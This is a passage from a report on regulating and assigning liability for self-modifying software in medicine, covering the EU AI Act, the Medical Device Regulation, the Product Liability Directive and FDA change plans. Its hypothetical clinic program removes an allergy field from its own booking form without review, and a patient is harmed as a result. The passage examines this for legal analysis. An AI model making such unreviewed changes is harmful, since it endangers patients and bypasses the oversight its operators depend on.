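These rules do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to take effect for devices in August 2027, but an amending law adopted in July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed this to August 2028, according to Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The European Commission may also relax some requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the necessary legislation. For the Act's separate list of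 high-risk uses, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first, the rules were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but the Commission had proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

Device makers must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which can require a new assessment after a significant change. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* notes that the regulation has no explicit provision for algorithms that keep learning. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change plans similar to FDA's, but the proposal was still pending in August 2026.

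### Who pays when changed software causes harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, determines who pays when a product injures someone, and it explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

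Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product first went on sale. That defence would have suited manufacturers of self-modifying software. The new directive keeps it, but not for defects that come from software, updates, missing safety updates or substantial modifications within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises the changes, or if it can still supply updates. Most companies that run software for their customers over the internet would have such control.

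Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. The directive's recitals, which guide courts but are not binding, add that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This counters a manufacturer's argument that the software made the change by itself.

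The recitals also treat a product that changes substantially through continuous learning as newly released when it changes. A program sold in 2025 might therefore come under the new directive if it rewrites itself substantially in 2027. Courts have not yet had the chance to decide whether it would, or how large the rewrite would have to be.

### A clinic's missing allergy field

Suppose that in 2029 a clinic in the EU uses a new program to schedule appointments. Patients complete a form when they book, and most leave the allergy field blank. One night the program rewrites the form without that field to make booking quicker. A week later, a doctor sees no allergy on a patient's form and prescribes penicillin. The patient is allergic to it and ends up in hospital.

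Device regulators would probably have had no say in the change. A program that only arranges appointments and stores answers is unlikely to count as a medical device, so the AI Act's rules for high-risk devices, including its rule on feedback loops, would not apply. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service notes, Congress has excluded software for administrative support and electronic patient records from the definition of a device. The clinic's program could therefore remove the field without an FDA change plan.

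The answer might be different if the program used the patient's answers to warn doctors about unsafe prescriptions. Under current EU rules, software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an assessment by an independent body, and an AI system that needs one is high-risk. Removing the allergy field would make the warnings less accurate, so unless the provider had planned for it, the change would probably be a substantial modification, and the provider would have needed a new assessment before the altered program went into use.

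Whether or not the program is a medical device, the patient could claim compensation:

| Who might have to answer | For what | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The program's vendor | The patient's injury, under the Product Liability Directive | Whether the form was defective if doctors ought to ask about allergies anyway |
| The supplier of the language model that wrote the change | The same injury, if the model was a defective component | Whether one bad change makes a general-purpose model defective |
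| The clinic | Careless treatment, under national law | Whether it was reasonable to rely on the form |
| The vendor, to the clinic | The clinic's own losses, under their contract | What the contract promised about automatic changes |

The vendor is in the weakest position. It designed a program that could remove safety information, and if it could still supply updates, it cannot defend itself by showing that the original form had an allergy field. Under the directive, it could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded this defence, but the risk of deleting a field that few people use is easy to foresee.

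A mistake by the clinic would not reduce what the vendor owes the patient. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the vendor and clinic can then dispute how to share it. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the clinic would have to rely on its contract to recover its own losses.

Human approval would change the clinic's position more than the vendor's. If a manager at the clinic had accepted the new form, as Janus Manager's developers did with its repairs, the patient would have a stronger argument that the clinic was careless. The approval would not remove the vendor's liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness. The clinic could also be treated as a manufacturer if it ran its own copy and substantially modified it outside the vendor's control. It is uncertain whether switching on an automatic rewriting feature would be enough,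 because the vendor designed and supplied that feature.

The patient would still have to prove that the missing field caused the injury. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, and if the vendor doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A record of every change, like the one Differ proposes for its per-user versions, would show when the field disappeared and why. Without it, the vendor might not be able to prove that the form the patient saw was safe.

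In the United States, the patient's claim would depend mainly on state law. Courts there have disagreed about whether software is a product, so similar injuries could lead to different results in different states.

### The case for advance plans

Without a plan, a maker's cheapest option is often to stop its software from changing. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost and paperwork of a new assessment often lead makers to sell a fixed model in the EU. A fixed model can become less accurate as patients, equipment and medical practice change, so it is not necessarily safer. A plan lets the maker correct this decline without waiting for another review.

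Plans also require the maker to choose a test before seeing the result. Fibresolve's protocol had already set the limit at a loss of 10 percentage points, so its maker could not decide after testing version 2 that a loss of 15 was acceptable. Many recent live trials and self-editing agents had no outside body to hold their designers to such a limit.

A plan can cover only changes that someone has anticipated. Freyer and colleagues argue that plans therefore leave out the open-ended adaptation of many advanced AI systems, and that in practice a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. The problem is greater for software that writes its own code. MOSS, for example, writes code to fix faults it has only just found, so nobody could describe that code or write a specific test for it in advance.

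A broader description would not solve the problem, because a plan that allowed a program to "improve the booking form in response to use" would let it remove the allergy field as well as make a harmless layout change. If the plan instead listed every permitted change, the program could only choose from that list, much like a website that tests pages its designers have already written.

A more promising plan would specify what must not change, much as Differ would let developers require a form to keep certain fields. It would also require every new version to pass a fixed set of safety tests. FDA officials suggested similar boundaries for automatic updates. This approach works better for protecting old functions than for judging new ones, which may cause harm in ways the fixed tests don't cover.

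The FDA is considering another approach for devices that use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency acknowledged that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing to be practical. It proposed assessing their competence with a process loosely based on how doctors are examined and licensed (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The assessment would cover the complete product as people use it, not just the language model.

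This would let a regulator judge a device without predicting everything it might produce. But a doctor is still the same person after passing an examination, while a program that rewrites itself may soon share little code with the version that passed. Regulators would have to repeat the examination after major rewrites, so they would still have to decide which changes are large enough to need a new review.
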